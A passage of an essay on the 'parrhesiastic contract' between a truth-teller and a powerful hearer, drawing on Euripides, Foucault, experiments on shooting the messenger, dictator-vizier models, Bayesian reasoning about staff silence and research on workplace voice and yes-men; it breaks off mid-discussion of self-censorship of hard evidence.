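# Whether a powerful person can be safely told bad news and dangerous ideas

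## The bargain between a speaker who knows and a hearer with power

People who learn of a failure, a mistake or a risky plan often have to report it to someone who can hurt them for doing so. An engineer may need to tell a director that a bridge is cracking, or a minister may need to tell a president that a war is going badly. The speaker is the person who has the information and decides whether to disclose it. The hearer is the person or body that would receive it and has power over the speaker. The hearer usually needs the information, and the common way to get it is to promise the speaker that no harm will follow. Writers since classical Athens have worried about whether speakers can trust such a promise.

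One of the oldest examples comes from the *Bacchae*, a tragedy that Euripides wrote in about 407 BCE. Pentheus, king of Thebes, is trying to stamp out the worship of the god Dionysus, whose female followers have left the city for the mountains. A herdsman brings news of them, but first asks whether he may speak freely, because he fears the king's temper. In Theodore Buckley's translation, Pentheus promises him "immunity from me in any case", since it is wrong to be angry with the just. He adds that the worse the story is, the harder he will punish the stranger who led the women astray. The herdsman then reports that the women have torn cattle apart with their bare hands, raided two villages and routed men whose spears drew no blood.

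The Greeks called the freedom the herdsman asks for *parrhesia*, literally "saying everything". The earliest surviving use reported in *free speech, fearless speech and the problem of parrhesia* (Carvalho, 2025) is also by Euripides, in his *Hippolytus* of 428 BCE.

### The parrhesiastic contract

In *Discourse and Truth*, a set of lectures at Berkeley, the French philosopher Michel Foucault (1983) called the exchange between king and herdsman a "parrhesiastic contract". The speaker knows a truth that the ruler lacks, but has no power. The ruler therefore promises not to punish the speaker for telling the truth, whatever it turns out to be, though he will punish whoever is responsible for the wrongs described. According to Foucault, such contracts became fairly important in the political life of Greek and Roman rulers, and ancient historians used them to judge a ruler's character. They considered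 a king good if he tolerated honest advisers' criticism of his decisions, and a tyrant if he ignored or punished those advisers.

Foucault also noted that Pentheus's promise "is only a moral obligation since it lacks all institutional foundation". The contract lowers the herdsman's risk in speaking but doesn't remove it, because he is the king's servant and has no court or third party to hold the king to his word if the king changes his mind.

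The promise also covers less than it seems to. Pentheus promises only that he himself will not punish the herdsman. He limits this immunity to the just and will decide who is just, which is a risk for a man about to report that women struck the ground and wine came out. He also says he will use the news to hurt someone else. The promise does not extend to the next speaker. When the herdsman has finished, the leader of the chorus says that she is afraid to speak freely to the king, but she defends Dionysus anyway.

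Pentheus keeps his word and leaves the herdsman alone. The bargain gets him a true report, but he makes poor use of it, ignoring the herdsman's advice to accept the god and calling out the army. Later in the play his mother, in a frenzy, helps to tear him to pieces.

A hearer can be safe to talk to and still not listen, as in a similar exchange in Herodotus's *Histories* (translated by A. D. Godley, 1920–1925). Herodotus describes Xerxes, king of Persia, asking the exiled Spartan king Demaratus whether the Greeks will resist his invasion. Demaratus asks whether he should tell the truth or try to please. Xerxes tells him to speak the truth and says he will be no worse off for it. Demaratus then warns that the Spartans will fight however few they are. Xerxes laughs, but he feels no anger and sends Demaratus away kindly. When the Spartans do prepare to fight to the death, Xerxes calls Demaratus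 back, and Demaratus reminds him that he mocked this warning before.

Some classicists doubt that the frank speaker was always weaker than the hearer. Carol Atack, in *Plato, Foucault and the conceptualisation of parrhēsia*, points out that Aristotle gives parrhesia to the great-souled man, who looks down on other people, and also treats it as the proper way for friends and brothers to talk. In most of Plato's dialogues, she argues, Socrates is the stronger party and the people he questions take the risk. This is a good objection to Foucault's account of the Greek word, but less so to his account of the herdsman, who is plainly the weaker party. It also shows that power over a speaker need not come from rank, since Socrates could make a man look foolish in front of his friends.

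A related dispute is whether parrhesia was a right. Konstan (2012), in *The Two Faces of Parrhêsia*, thinks that talk of rights is anachronistic here and that the word described an expectation that one could voice unpopular opinions without fear of repression. A speaker today needs something close to that expectation. A safe channel is any arrangement under which a speaker can disclose something without expecting to be worse off for it. A law may produce that expectation, and so may a hearer's long record of good behaviour, but a formal right that nobody trusts does not.

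### The hearer takes a risk too

Foucault set the *Bacchae* beside another play by Euripides, the *Electra*, in which the contract goes wrong for the powerful hearer. Years before the action begins, Queen Clytemnestra killed her husband Agamemnon, and their daughter Electra has hated her ever since. Electra's brother Orestes has now come home and killed the queen's new husband. He is hiding with the body in Electra's house when Clytemnestra arrives, knowing nothing about it. She explains that she killed Agamemnon because he had sacrificed another of their daughters, then invites Electra to answer her freely. Electra asks whether her mother will listen first and punish her afterwards. Clytemnestra says no, and Electra denounces her.

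The queen keeps her promise and forgives what she has heard. A few minutes later she walks into the house and her children kill her. Foucault writes that the contract had become "a subversive trap" for the person who granted it.

The scene does not quite show that listening is dangerous, because Electra had already lured her mother to the house with a false story about having given birth, and Orestes would have been waiting with or without the conversation. But the promise bound only Clytemnestra, who gave up her right to punish Electra without any promise from her in return. Foucault passes over what Electra says near the end of her speech, that if murder requires murder, then she and Orestes must kill their mother. Clytemnestra had agreed to hear her daughter's opinions without punishing them, and she seems to have taken this plain statement of the plan as one more opinion.

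Most hearers have less dramatic things to lose. In *The Prince*, Niccolò Machiavelli worried about the loss of respect. He argued that a ruler can escape flatterers only by showing that the truth does not offend him, but that people stop respecting a ruler if everyone may tell him the truth. He therefore advised the prince to choose a few wise advisers and let only them speak freely, and only on matters he asks about. The prince should show his anger if he finds that someone has kept the truth from him. This arrangement protects the prince's standing, but Machiavelli does not account for the news it would keep from him. It would have kept the herdsman from telling Pentheus about the raids, because the herdsman was not a chosen adviser and Pentheus could not have asked about raids he had not heard of.

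A hearer who promises never to punish speakers also loses a defence against bad advice. In democratic Athens, the political theorist Matthew Landauer explained in an interview with Andy Fitch, citizens voting in the assembly answered to nobody for their votes, while the politicians who advised them could face fines or even death for an unlawful proposal. In Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War*, one of those politicians complains to the assembly that it punishes the adviser for a mistake they all shared. He says the citizens would decide more carefully if those who followed advice suffered along with those who gave it. Landauer accepts the complaint up to a point, but he still thinks that a city with no way to sanction dangerous proposals invites people to manipulate it. The same worry applies to any hearer who relies on people with interests of their own, because a promise of safety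 meant for honest speakers will attract some dishonest ones.

### What the speaker discloses

How much a hearer can reasonably promise depends on what the speaker has to say. Suppose a restaurant cook arrives one morning to find the cold room warm and the meat spoiled. If the compressor failed overnight, the cook has bad news about the world. Nobody did anything wrong, and the owner has no good reason to punish the cook.

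If the door stood open all night because the cook or a colleague forgot to latch it, the cook has a fault to disclose. Foucault counted a confession as parrhesia when someone makes it freely, out of a sense of duty, to a person who can punish them, but not when judges force it out of them. When someone is at fault, the owner has a legitimate reason to be hard on them, apart from any dislike of bad news.

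The cook might instead have noticed that a bent fork opens the back door, or might know that two of the waiters plan to empty the till on Saturday. Here the cook knows of a dangerous idea or plan, and the harm is still to come. Telling others about the fork makes theft more likely, and so does keeping quiet about the waiters' plan. An owner who has promised not to act on anything the cook says may have made a promise that nobody ought to keep.

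A single report can combine bad news, a confession and a dangerous idea. King Pentheus promised the herdsman immunity before hearing his report. The herdsman then told him about the raids and admitted that he and his friends had tried to ambush the king's mother to earn his gratitude, but had run away. He ended by recommending a god whom the king had set out to suppress.

### What the speaker fears

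The obvious fear is punishment. Foucault's tyrant may exile or kill the philosopher who criticises him. Foucault also counted smaller losses. Someone who tells a friend that he is behaving badly risks the friendship, and an orator who opposes the majority risks his popularity. This kind of dislike can arise without anyone deciding on it, so it is hard to promise that it won't. Even an owner who promises not to sack the cook can hardly promise to like the cook as much as before.

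A speaker may also fear that the hearer will use the information against them. Foucault excluded this danger from parrhesia. A defendant whose true statement at a trial helps to convict him is in danger, but not because he hurt or angered the person he was talking to. The distinction makes sense for defining a Greek idea, but it makes little difference to somebody deciding whether to speak. If the owner remembers the open door when choosing the next head cook and picks someone else because of it, the cook loses the job whether or not the owner is angry.

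The speaker may also fear that the hearer will pass the information on. The owner may be entirely understanding but mention the story to the head chef, who is not, and the cook then has to deal with the head chef.

### Retaliation, confidentiality and non-use

These fears call for different promises, and people often make one while the person they are promising thinks they have made another. For example, a cook might tell the owner that he left the door open.

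Retaliation is harming a speaker because of what they disclosed, either by punishing them or by using the information against them. The owner retaliates if they take the cook off the well-paid weekend shifts because of what the cook said. If the owner would never have found out about the door otherwise, the cook has lost the shifts by speaking, even if the owner says the door was the reason, and the rest of the kitchen will learn to keep quiet.

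Confidentiality is a promise not to pass information on. The owner keeps it by not telling the head chef, or anyone else, what the cook said. The owner can keep this promise and still cut the cook's shifts in response to what the cook said.

A non-use promise is a promise not to act on information against the person who gave it, or against someone they name. The owner agrees to ignore the open door when choosing the next head cook. If a colleague left it open, the owner agrees not to sack that colleague because of the report. The owner can still throw out the meat, fit a door that closes by itself and, unless they have also promised confidentiality, tell other people what happened. Pentheus offered the herdsman much less, promising to spare him but use everything he said against the stranger.

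Modern law backs some of these promises with institutions. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which covers people who report breaches of EU law, requires member states to ensure that nobody beyond the authorised staff learns a reporter's identity without the reporter's explicit consent. If a reporter shows in court that they made a report and then suffered some detriment, the court must presume retaliation, and whoever imposed the detriment must prove that they had good grounds. The protection also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer at work because of their connection with the reporter. Foucault found this kind of foundation missing in Thebes. The directive covers only certain reports, though, and many speakers still have little to rely on except the hearer's word.

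Electra's question to her mother raises most of the difficulty in trusting the hearer's promise. The speaker tells the truth first, and the hearer decides afterwards whether to keep the promise. The speaker therefore needs a credible commitment, a promise that others have reason to expect the hearer to keep when breaking it becomes tempting. Pentheus, Xerxes and Clytemnestra all kept their promises, but the herdsman could not have known that Pentheus would when he spoke. He had only one sentence from the king, which he had asked for because he feared the king's temper.

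## Why people punish those who bring bad news

Pentheus let his herdsman go, but Tigranes II, who became king of Armenia in about 95 BCE, punished the man who brought him bad news. The Roman general Lucullus had marched on Armenia because Tigranes had given refuge to a kinsman whom the Romans wanted. In Plutarch's account, which Everyday Psych's *The Bearer of Bad News* quotes, Tigranes had the first messenger to report the advance beheaded, and nobody dared to tell him any more.

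The messenger had not caused the invasion, and killing him did nothing to stop it. Psychologists have found a much milder form of the same impulse in people who had just missed a chance to win two dollars. A listener may also have reasons other than temper for punishing a speaker, and some of those reasons are better than others.

### Dislike of an innocent messenger

People often think badly of those who criticise them, and they may have reason to, because a critic can be unfair. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) avoids this complication by reporting eleven experiments in which the messengers had no control over the news they brought.

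*"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes experiments by John and her colleagues on how people react to those who bring bad news. In one, a research assistant picked a number from a hat, and the participant won $2 or nothing depending on whether it was odd or even. A second assistant read the number out, and losers rated this person as less likeable than winners did. Another experiment asked people to imagine a hospital visit at which one nurse told them whether a skin biopsy showed cancer and a second nurse booked their next appointment. Bad news lowered their opinion of the first nurse only. The researchers also found that this dislike was distinct from the reaction to hearing something one disagrees with.

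The researchers think people dislike bearers of bad news partly because they want to make sense of chance events. In their experiments, bad news strengthened this desire, and when the researchers strengthened it directly, participants disliked the bearers more. Participants also disliked them more when the news was surprising. Those who imagined an airline employee announcing a three-hour delay liked the employee least when they also learned that another plane had taken their slot.

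People sometimes make sense of bad luck by deciding that somebody wanted it. In another experiment, people could win 50 cents by guessing whether the next day's main headline in the *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong tended to think that the researcher who told them the result had hoped they would lose. This suspicion may add to the dislike. In the last two experiments, participants disliked the messenger less when they knew that the messenger meant well, for example because the messenger would also win money if the participant's number came up. Everyday Psych adds that apologies and expressions of sympathy did not have this effect. An engineer who reports that a bridge is cracking may therefore get a better hearing if the listener knows that the engineer drives over it every morning than if the engineer only expresses sympathy.

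These experiments measured opinions. The sums were tiny, some of the situations were imaginary, and participants who disliked the research assistant could not act on it. No other team appears to have published a direct replication, although related research mostly points the same way. *Physicians' Lived Experience of Breaking Bad News in Clinical Practice* cites several studies in which people blamed messengers and suspected them of ill will over things the messengers could not control. Torres (2018) describes work by Paul Green and colleagues at Harvard Business School, who analysed the peer reviews of 300 employees and found that people avoided co-workers who had criticised them and sought out kinder ones. Those employees were reacting to their co-workers' judgements of them, so some may have had a fair complaint.

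### From dislike to a smaller payment

In *Why Blame?* (2013), Gurdal, Miller and Rustichini tested whether people will also take money from someone over an event that person could not control. They recruited 554 economics students and put them in new pairs each round. One student, the agent, chose between a lottery and a safe payment on behalf of the other, the principal. A public die roll then settled the lottery, so the principal always saw what the rejected option would have paid. The principal could then divide up to $15 of the experimenters' money between the agent and a randomly chosen third person.

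Principals gave their agents less whenever the other option would have paid better, whether the agent had picked the lottery and the die came up badly or had played safe and it came up well. The pattern persisted when generosity cost the principals something and when the researchers extended the game from ten rounds to twenty-five.

Gurdal and colleagues suggest that the principals were following a habit that works well elsewhere. Outside the laboratory, a bad result often means that somebody was careless, and people who treat an unfamiliar situation as a familiar one will keep punishing bad results even when a die caused them. The same habit could explain why people punish messengers. In a restaurant kitchen, the person who announces that the meat has gone off quite often had something to do with it. Someone who has learned this may go on suspecting messengers even when the suspicion makes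 no sense.

### What the news reveals about the speaker

Bad news is sometimes evidence against the person who brings it. Under the informativeness principle, a rule economists have for contracts, an employer should base pay only on signals that carry information about what the worker did. A hearer could apply the same rule when judging someone who brings bad news. The number in the hat was not evidence about the person who read it out, so participants who thought less of that person made a mistake. But an engineer who reports that a third bridge they designed has cracked gives the director good reason to doubt their designs.

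Someone who hears bad news has to separate what the problem shows about the messenger from what the decision to report it shows. Suppose one of five cooks left the cold room open overnight. Each cook is equally likely to be the one who finds the spoiled meat, but the guilty cook would report it only half as often as an innocent one. Before anyone speaks, each cook has a one in five chance of being guilty. Once a cook reports the meat, that cook's chance falls to one in nine. The spoiled meat is evidence against all five cooks, but the report is evidence in favour of the cook who made it, so the owner has less reason to suspect that cook than any of the others.

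The result changes if only the guilty cook could have known the door was open. A cook who says it was open between two and three in the morning, when nobody else was in the building, has more or less admitted leaving it open. The owner may then fairly conclude that this cook is careless with doors and ask someone else to lock up. That need not be a punishment, since the owner might do the same with a blameless cook who was too short to reach the latch. A penalty is justified only if the cook could have shut the door and should have.

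### Suspicions of disloyalty

Bad news can also make a hearer wonder whose side the speaker is on. Thürmer, McCrea and Beck (2025), in *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures*, measured how much this matters with 2,207 people in China, Canada and Japan. Each participant read short comments describing people of some nationality as difficult to work with. The researchers assigned sources to the comments at random, so the same words sometimes came from someone of that nationality and sometimes from a foreigner.

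When comments criticised their own country, participants found them less constructive if a foreigner had apparently written them. The difference was fairly small, at 0.32 standard deviations, but appeared in all three countries. Participants also felt angrier, by 0.21 standard deviations, and gave the foreign commenter a smaller bonus, by 0.20. The bonus was tickets in a lottery for about $50. Participants received five tickets plus half as many as they awarded, so someone who gave a commenter none instead of the maximum twelve gave up six of their own. Canadian and Japanese participants also gave lower ratings to a foreigner who criticised a country other than the participants' own, which suggests that wounded pride is only part of the explanation.

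Thürmer and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because the foreigner's and the compatriot's words were identical. That seems too harsh for the first result. Their measure of constructiveness included whether the writer cared about the country, and it is reasonable to guess that a foreigner cares less. Participants also couldn't check whether the Japanese really are difficult to work with, so they had little to go on except the source. It is harder to excuse people who gave up their own lottery tickets to punish the foreigner for criticism they would have taken better from a compatriot.

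A hearer who doubts a speaker's loyalty has a reason to check what the speaker says, and less reason to trust claims that nobody can check. Xerxes could easily have suspected Demaratus, an exiled Spartan who kept warning him how brave the Spartans were. But Demaratus's feelings about his old city didn't affect whether his warning was true, and Xerxes could have sent someone else to check it. Punishing a speaker for disloyalty is justified when the speaker has done something disloyal, such as inventing the report.

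Speakers may be able to ease this suspicion by explaining their intentions. In *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism*, participants who were criticized for selfish decisions thought the criticism more unfair when it came from outside their group. Participants whose critics stated their intentions showed no such gap. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because a small gap can disappear by chance in one set of participants.

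### The capable adviser as a capable traitor

A ruler may also fear an adviser for being competent. Egorov and Sonin model this problem in *Dictators and Their Viziers*. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits their model as the first to treat the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In it, enemies who want to overthrow the ruler need help from the vizier, the ruler's chief minister, who has to judge whether they will succeed. A well-informed vizier is better at telling strong plotters from weak ones and so knows when joining them would be worthwhile.

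As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose a vizier gains 10 by joining a plot that succeeds and loses 20 by joining one that fails, and half of all plotters are strong enough to win. A vizier who cannot tell which ones are strong expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 from joining, so he stays loyal. A vizier who judges plotters correctly 80% of the time expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 from joining one who looks strong, so he joins. The ruler is safer with the first vizier, but that vizier will also be worse at judging generals and harvests.

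Now suppose the ruler is more secure, so only 20 of every 100 plotters are strong. The sharper vizier recognises 16 of those 20 but also mistakes 16 of the 80 weak ones for strong. A plotter who looks strong is now strong only half the time, so joining is worth −5 again and even the sharper vizier stays loyal. This fits Egorov and Sonin's conclusion that weak and vulnerable dictators are especially likely to hire mediocre but loyal subordinates. They add that a dictator cannot credibly promise to let a failed plotter live, even when a lighter punishment would serve the dictator better. They think this helps explain why democracies usually have more talented people in government.

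*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) models subordinates who choose how loyal to be, which affects the ruler's chance of survival. Capable people often have good prospects elsewhere, so they have less reason to stay loyal to a ruler who may fall. These models cannot predict what a given dictator will do. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin called the vizier paper a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is of little use for precise forecasts.

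The vizier in these models is a potential traitor, but a minister who brings bad news can look like one too. A minister who warns the king that the palace guard would not fight for him has shown that he can see where the king is weak. This gives the king reason to respect the minister's judgement more and perhaps to worry more about him. However, a minister who meant to betray the king would have done better to keep quiet, so the warning is also some evidence of loyalty. A frightened king might sensibly give command of the guard to someone else, but he has no grounds for punishing the minister, who has so far only noticed a weakness and reported it honestly.

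### Punishment as a warning to others

A hearer might punish a speaker mainly for the effect on everyone else. The economist Friedrich Hayek, quoted by Gurdal and colleagues, thought that people hold one another responsible to change how they behave, whether or not the person blamed could have acted differently. The University of Melbourne's *Why Blame?*, a summary of the experiment for general readers, illustrates the idea with a scene from *The Godfather*. Don Corleone tells the heads of the other Mafia families that he will blame some of them if his son has any accident, even if he is struck by lightning. Because the threat covers accidents, nobody can escape blame by disguising a murder as an accident.

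Corleone threatens to blame his rivals even if his son is struck by lightning. That is unfair to anyone he punishes for a real lightning strike, but it gives his rivals a reason to leave his son alone. If he instead threatened whoever told him that his son was dead, the threat would protect nobody and he would be the last to hear. An employer who cannot watch people work has a similar justification for paying them less after bad results. This reasoning can justify penalties tied to a result, but not punishing the person who reports it, who may have had no part in it.

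Some people punish bad news because they want it kept quiet. A bank director may forbid staff to discuss a cash shortage because depositors would panic, and may reasonably discipline a clerk who announces it in the lobby. But the danger comes from depositors hearing the news, so it gives the director no reason to punish a clerk who reports it privately. Others want to be able to claim later that nobody told them. A director of bridges who discourages reports of cracks may fare better at an inquiry. This explains the punishment but doesn't justify it, because the director protects himself at the expense of the engineer and everyone who uses the bridge.

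### Penalties for the fault and penalties for telling

Two principles from Gurdal and colleagues clarify the moral difference. Under the control principle, people are responsible only for events they control, and under the merit principle, they deserve blame or praise only for what they are responsible for. A cook who forgot to latch the door meets both conditions for blame. The cook could have latched it, and the owner lost the meat because the cook did not.

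The cook also controlled whether to tell the owner, so the control principle alone does not rule out a penalty for telling. Telling should not be penalized because it was the right thing to do. It let the owner throw out the meat before anyone ate it. The cook could have avoided a penalty for the open door by being more careful, which is what the owner wants. But the cook could avoid a penalty for telling only by saying nothing, and then the customers would eat the meat.

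On Hayek's view, the purpose of blame is to improve conduct, so blaming people for honest reports defeats that purpose. The control principle also rules out blame for honest reports, but the two views disagree about bad luck. Under the control principle, a cook whose compressor failed deserves no penalty, while a follower of Hayek might accept one if it made cooks check their compressors more often.

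To find out whether they are penalising the mistake or the telling, an owner can ask what they would have done if an inspector had found the open door. If the cook would have lost one weekend shift after an inspector's report but loses two after confessing, the second lost shift is a penalty for telling. That penalty also violates another standard of fairness that Gurdal and colleagues mention, the equal treatment of equals, because two cooks who made the same mistake should not be treated differently merely because one was honest. The comparison has to include everything the cook did. A cook who knew about the door at midnight but mentioned it only after lunch was also at fault for waiting, and the owner can penalise the delay without penalising the report.

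An owner can pass this test and still give staff a reason to keep quiet. Suppose the fine for leaving the door open is $100, no matter who reports it, and the owner has a one in ten chance of finding out without being told. A cook who left it open loses $10 on average by keeping quiet and $100 by owning up. Owning up therefore costs the cook an extra $90 on average, even though the owner punishes only the open door.

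## What fear of punishment does to the information a hearer gets

Some cooks will admit they left the cold room open, even when keeping quiet would be safer for them, because they don't want customers to eat bad meat. Whether people speak up depends on the good they expect it to do as well as the harm it may bring them.

### The speaker's choice

A speaker who thinks the matter through will speak only if

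chance of being heard × good that would follow > chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation

Suppose an engineer finds cracks in a bridge and would pay $50,000 of their own money to have it repaired. They think there is a 40% chance that the director will act on a report, so reporting the cracks is worth $20,000 to them. Losing their job would cost them $200,000. If they think there is a 5% chance of being sacked for reporting, the expected cost is $10,000 and they report the cracks. At 15%, the expected cost is $30,000 and they say nothing. The break-even point is 10%, so an engineer can be fairly confident that the director won't sack them and still have good reason to keep quiet.

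A collapse might cost the public $50 million, but that loss affects an engineer's decision to speak up only as far as the engineer cares about the public. Because a warning mostly benefits other people and retaliation mostly harms the speaker, the speaker may keep quiet even when the warning would be worth far more than the job they might lose.

A hearer can also silence people without threatening anyone. If the director files every report and does nothing, the chance of being heard falls to zero, and then the slightest risk is enough to keep the engineer quiet. Gallup found that 23% of employees had witnessed or knew of unethical behaviour at work, and only 43% of those had reported it. When Gallup asked why people had not reported it, 22% said they thought nobody would act, 20% said they feared retaliation, and 9% said they had had a bad experience after reporting something before. Even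 if everybody believed a promise not to retaliate, it would do little for people who expect the hearer to ignore them. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* advises managers to tell staff what happened to their ideas and to explain why they dropped any.

### What silence is worth as evidence

Now suppose the director oversees 100 projects and one in five has a serious problem. To keep the sums simple, assume that staff never report a problem that isn't there. Before hearing from anybody, the director should put the chance of a problem in any one project at 20%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance for a project that nobody has complained about:

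P(problem given silence) = P(silence given a problem) × P(problem) ÷ P(silence)

If staff report 90% of problems, they stay silent about the other 10%, and they are always silent about sound projects. The chance of a problem is then (0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) = 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2.4%. If fear cuts reporting to 20%, it is (0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) = 0.16 ÷ 0.96, or about 16.7%. The same sums in whole projects look like this:

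| | Staff report 90% of problems | Staff report 20% of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that staff report | 18 | 4 |
| Problems that staff keep quiet about | 2 | 16 |
| Sound projects | 80 | 80 |
| Chance of a problem in a silent project | 2 in 82 (2.4%) | 16 in 96 (16.7%) |

When staff are frightened, silence lowers the chance of a problem only from 20% to 16.7%, so the director learns very little from it. But the office looks healthier because the director now hears about four problems instead of eighteen.

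A director who doesn't know that staff are frightened will badly underestimate the number of unreported problems. If they receive four reports and believe that staff report 90% of problems, they will conclude that only four or five of the hundred projects had one. They will put the chance of a problem in a project with no report at about 0.5%, when it is more than thirty times that. The director can't tell from the number of reports whether the projects are sound or the staff are afraid, but they can find out by inspecting projects with no report. In a random sample of 30, they should expect to find about five serious problems if staff are reporting 20% of them, and fewer than one if staff are reporting 90%.

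The example also treats every problem as equally likely to be reported. Fear probably does most to stop people reporting problems that would embarrass someone senior, so the four problems the director hears about may be the ones that embarrass nobody.

### Reluctance when nobody threatens punishment

People hold back some bad news even from hearers who have no power over them. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser published an experiment designed, according to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, to exclude obvious rewards and punishments for delivering the message. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes the procedure. While each of 36 participants worked on a dummy task, an experimenter came in and announced that an absent participant should phone home for some good news or some bad news. The experimenters then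 left, and an actor playing the absent participant walked in.

All but one of the real participants told the actor that there was a message. Of those with good news, 82% also said that it was good, but only 26% of those with bad news said that it was bad, even though the actor asked whether they knew anything more about the call. The sample was small, so these percentages are rough, but the gap is very wide.

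An actor who knew these habits could have guessed that the news was bad. If good and bad news are equally common, a person who mentions a message but won't say what kind it is has bad news about 80% of the time (0.74 ÷ (0.74 + 0.18) = 0.80). The director with 100 projects has no such clue, because nobody mentions having a message and most of the silence comes from projects that are going well.

In a follow-up in 1972, Tesser, Rosen and a colleague had participants take a phone message for one of two people who had just left a waiting room. If the other person came back first, 85% of participants mentioned the call and said whether the news was good or bad. If the person the message was for came back first, every participant passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. People seem reluctant mainly to tell bad news to the person it affects. Office staff could therefore discuss the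 cracks in a bridge with each other but not with the director who commissioned it.

*Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* reports a similar reluctance among strangers. The researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities. When the message was important, finders returned more of the postcards with good news than with bad news in every city except Madrid. Nobody could have punished them for posting a card, so people would still withhold some bad news from a hearer even if they had no fear of punishment.

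An explicit duty to pass on bad news may help. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers who had to tell the supervisors below them whether the company had approved the supervisors' budget requests. When the answer was no, the students chose to deliver it in person significantly more often than by memo or telephone, although the researchers had expected them to prefer memos. But the students were giving bad news to subordinates, so the experiment shows little about whether a duty would be enough for somebody who has to tell the boss.

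### Unspoken rules about speaking up

Employees rarely do the engineer's sum from scratch. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) ran four studies of "implicit voice theories", beliefs about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate that people take for granted and seldom test. Edmondson writes in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety* that they began with more than 230 interviews with staff at every level of a multinational technology firm, and that people were holding back suggestions for improvement as well as bad news. The later studies used surveys to check how common the beliefs were elsewhere and to measure five of them.

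Agility Visual reproduces five sample statements from the surveys. One is that whoever helped to create a process will probably take offence if others suggest changes. Another is that you should not raise a problem unless you have a clear solution. Two more are that speaking up in front of the boss's own superiors makes the boss look bad, and that raising something in front of the group without telling the boss first does too. The fifth is that organisations reward people for going along quietly.

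Some of these beliefs are good manners, and some will be accurate about a particular boss, but people apply them without checking. The belief about solutions especially discourages early warnings, because the first engineer to notice a crack usually doesn't yet know how to fix it. Detert and Edmondson found that the beliefs helped explain silence even after they had allowed for personality, attitudes and working conditions. A director's announcement that it is now safe to speak may therefore have no effect on an engineer who learned at school not to contradict the teacher.

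In *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, Knoll, Neves and colleagues tested whether people also pick up such beliefs at work. They surveyed 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organisations in Portugal. Members of the same team tended to hold similar beliefs, and about 23% of the variation was between teams. The survey also asked how often people had kept quiet in the past six weeks out of fear, and how often because they thought nothing would change. Teams that rated their own manager as more open reported less of both kinds of silence. The organisation's general climate had a weaker link with silence out of resignation and no reliable link with silence out of fear.

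This suggests that staff judge the risk mostly by the person they report to. But the same employees rated the manager and described their own silence at the same time, so a disgruntled team may have given gloomy answers to both questions. Teams might also share beliefs because like-minded people joined them.

### What happens to people who report

ECI's *GBES 2023* (2023), an international survey of business ethics, found that 46% of employees who had reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation. This figure measures perceived retaliation, and some employees may have blamed a deserved bad review on their report. It also leaves out everyone who kept quiet, many presumably because they expected worse. If an engineer took 46% as the chance of retaliation, reporting would make sense only if its expected good was nearly half as large as the harm from retaliation. But retaliation can range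 from being snubbed to being fired, and an engineer might accept a 46% chance of being snubbed.

Staff also learn how risky it is to report a problem from what happens to their colleagues. An employee interviewed for *Breaking the silence*, a study of mistreatment at work, described a colleague who reported a supervisor for verbal abuse. Nothing happened to the supervisor, but the colleague's managers began to document every small mistake, lowered the colleague's performance rating and gave a promotion to someone else. "After that, nobody reports anything," the employee said. A supervisor who punishes one report may deter dozens of later ones, most of which would have had nothing to do with the supervisor.

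In a small group, everyone can work out who spoke. *Workplace bullying, speak-up climate and perceived patient safety compromise among radiographers* reports that radiographers in the United Kingdom feared being identified, particularly in small departments. An anonymous form that only leaves off the name gives people in such departments little protection.

### Advisers who guess what the boss thinks

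Fear can distort reports as well as prevent them, and a bonus can distort them too. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast considered a manager who pays a worker to find something out but cannot check the answer against the facts. The manager instead compares the answer with their own impression and pays more when the two are close. The worker has some idea of what the manager thinks, perhaps from office gossip, and so has a reason to move the answer towards it.

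Suppose the engineer's measurements suggest that repairs will cost $10 million, and the engineer has heard that the director expects $6 million. If the two estimates are equally reliable, the director should settle on their average, $8 million. But an engineer who wants to look competent reports $8 million instead of $10 million. The director averages that with their own $6 million and settles on $7 million, unaware that the engineer's figure already included the director's estimate.

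The director cannot correct for flattery without knowing what the engineer has heard about the director's own figure. An engineer who knows that figure exactly and cares only about the bonus will repeat it, and the director will learn nothing. A flat salary would remove the reason to shade the estimate, but it would also remove the reason to measure carefully, so Prendergast's manager has to trade honesty against effort. The problem shrinks when the truth comes out soon enough to base pay on it. For example, if the director could wait for the builder's final bill before setting the bonus, the engineer would do best to predict the bill.

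The director in this model wants an honest estimate and rewards what looks like accuracy. Nobody gets angry or punishes dissent, but the engineer still leans towards the director's opinion. Promising not to punish disagreement would not solve this unless the director also stopped treating disagreement as a sign of poor work.

### Facts that people can prove and still keep back

Hard evidence may not protect the speaker who presents it, even though a photograph of a crack shows the same crack whoever took it. *Self-Censorship of Hard Information* (Orzach, 2025) shows why, using a model in which a social scientist advises a university dean on affirmative action. Some social scientists want what the dean wants, and others are biased. Both types may find relevant data, which they can hide but cannot fake, and both want the dean to think they are unbiased.

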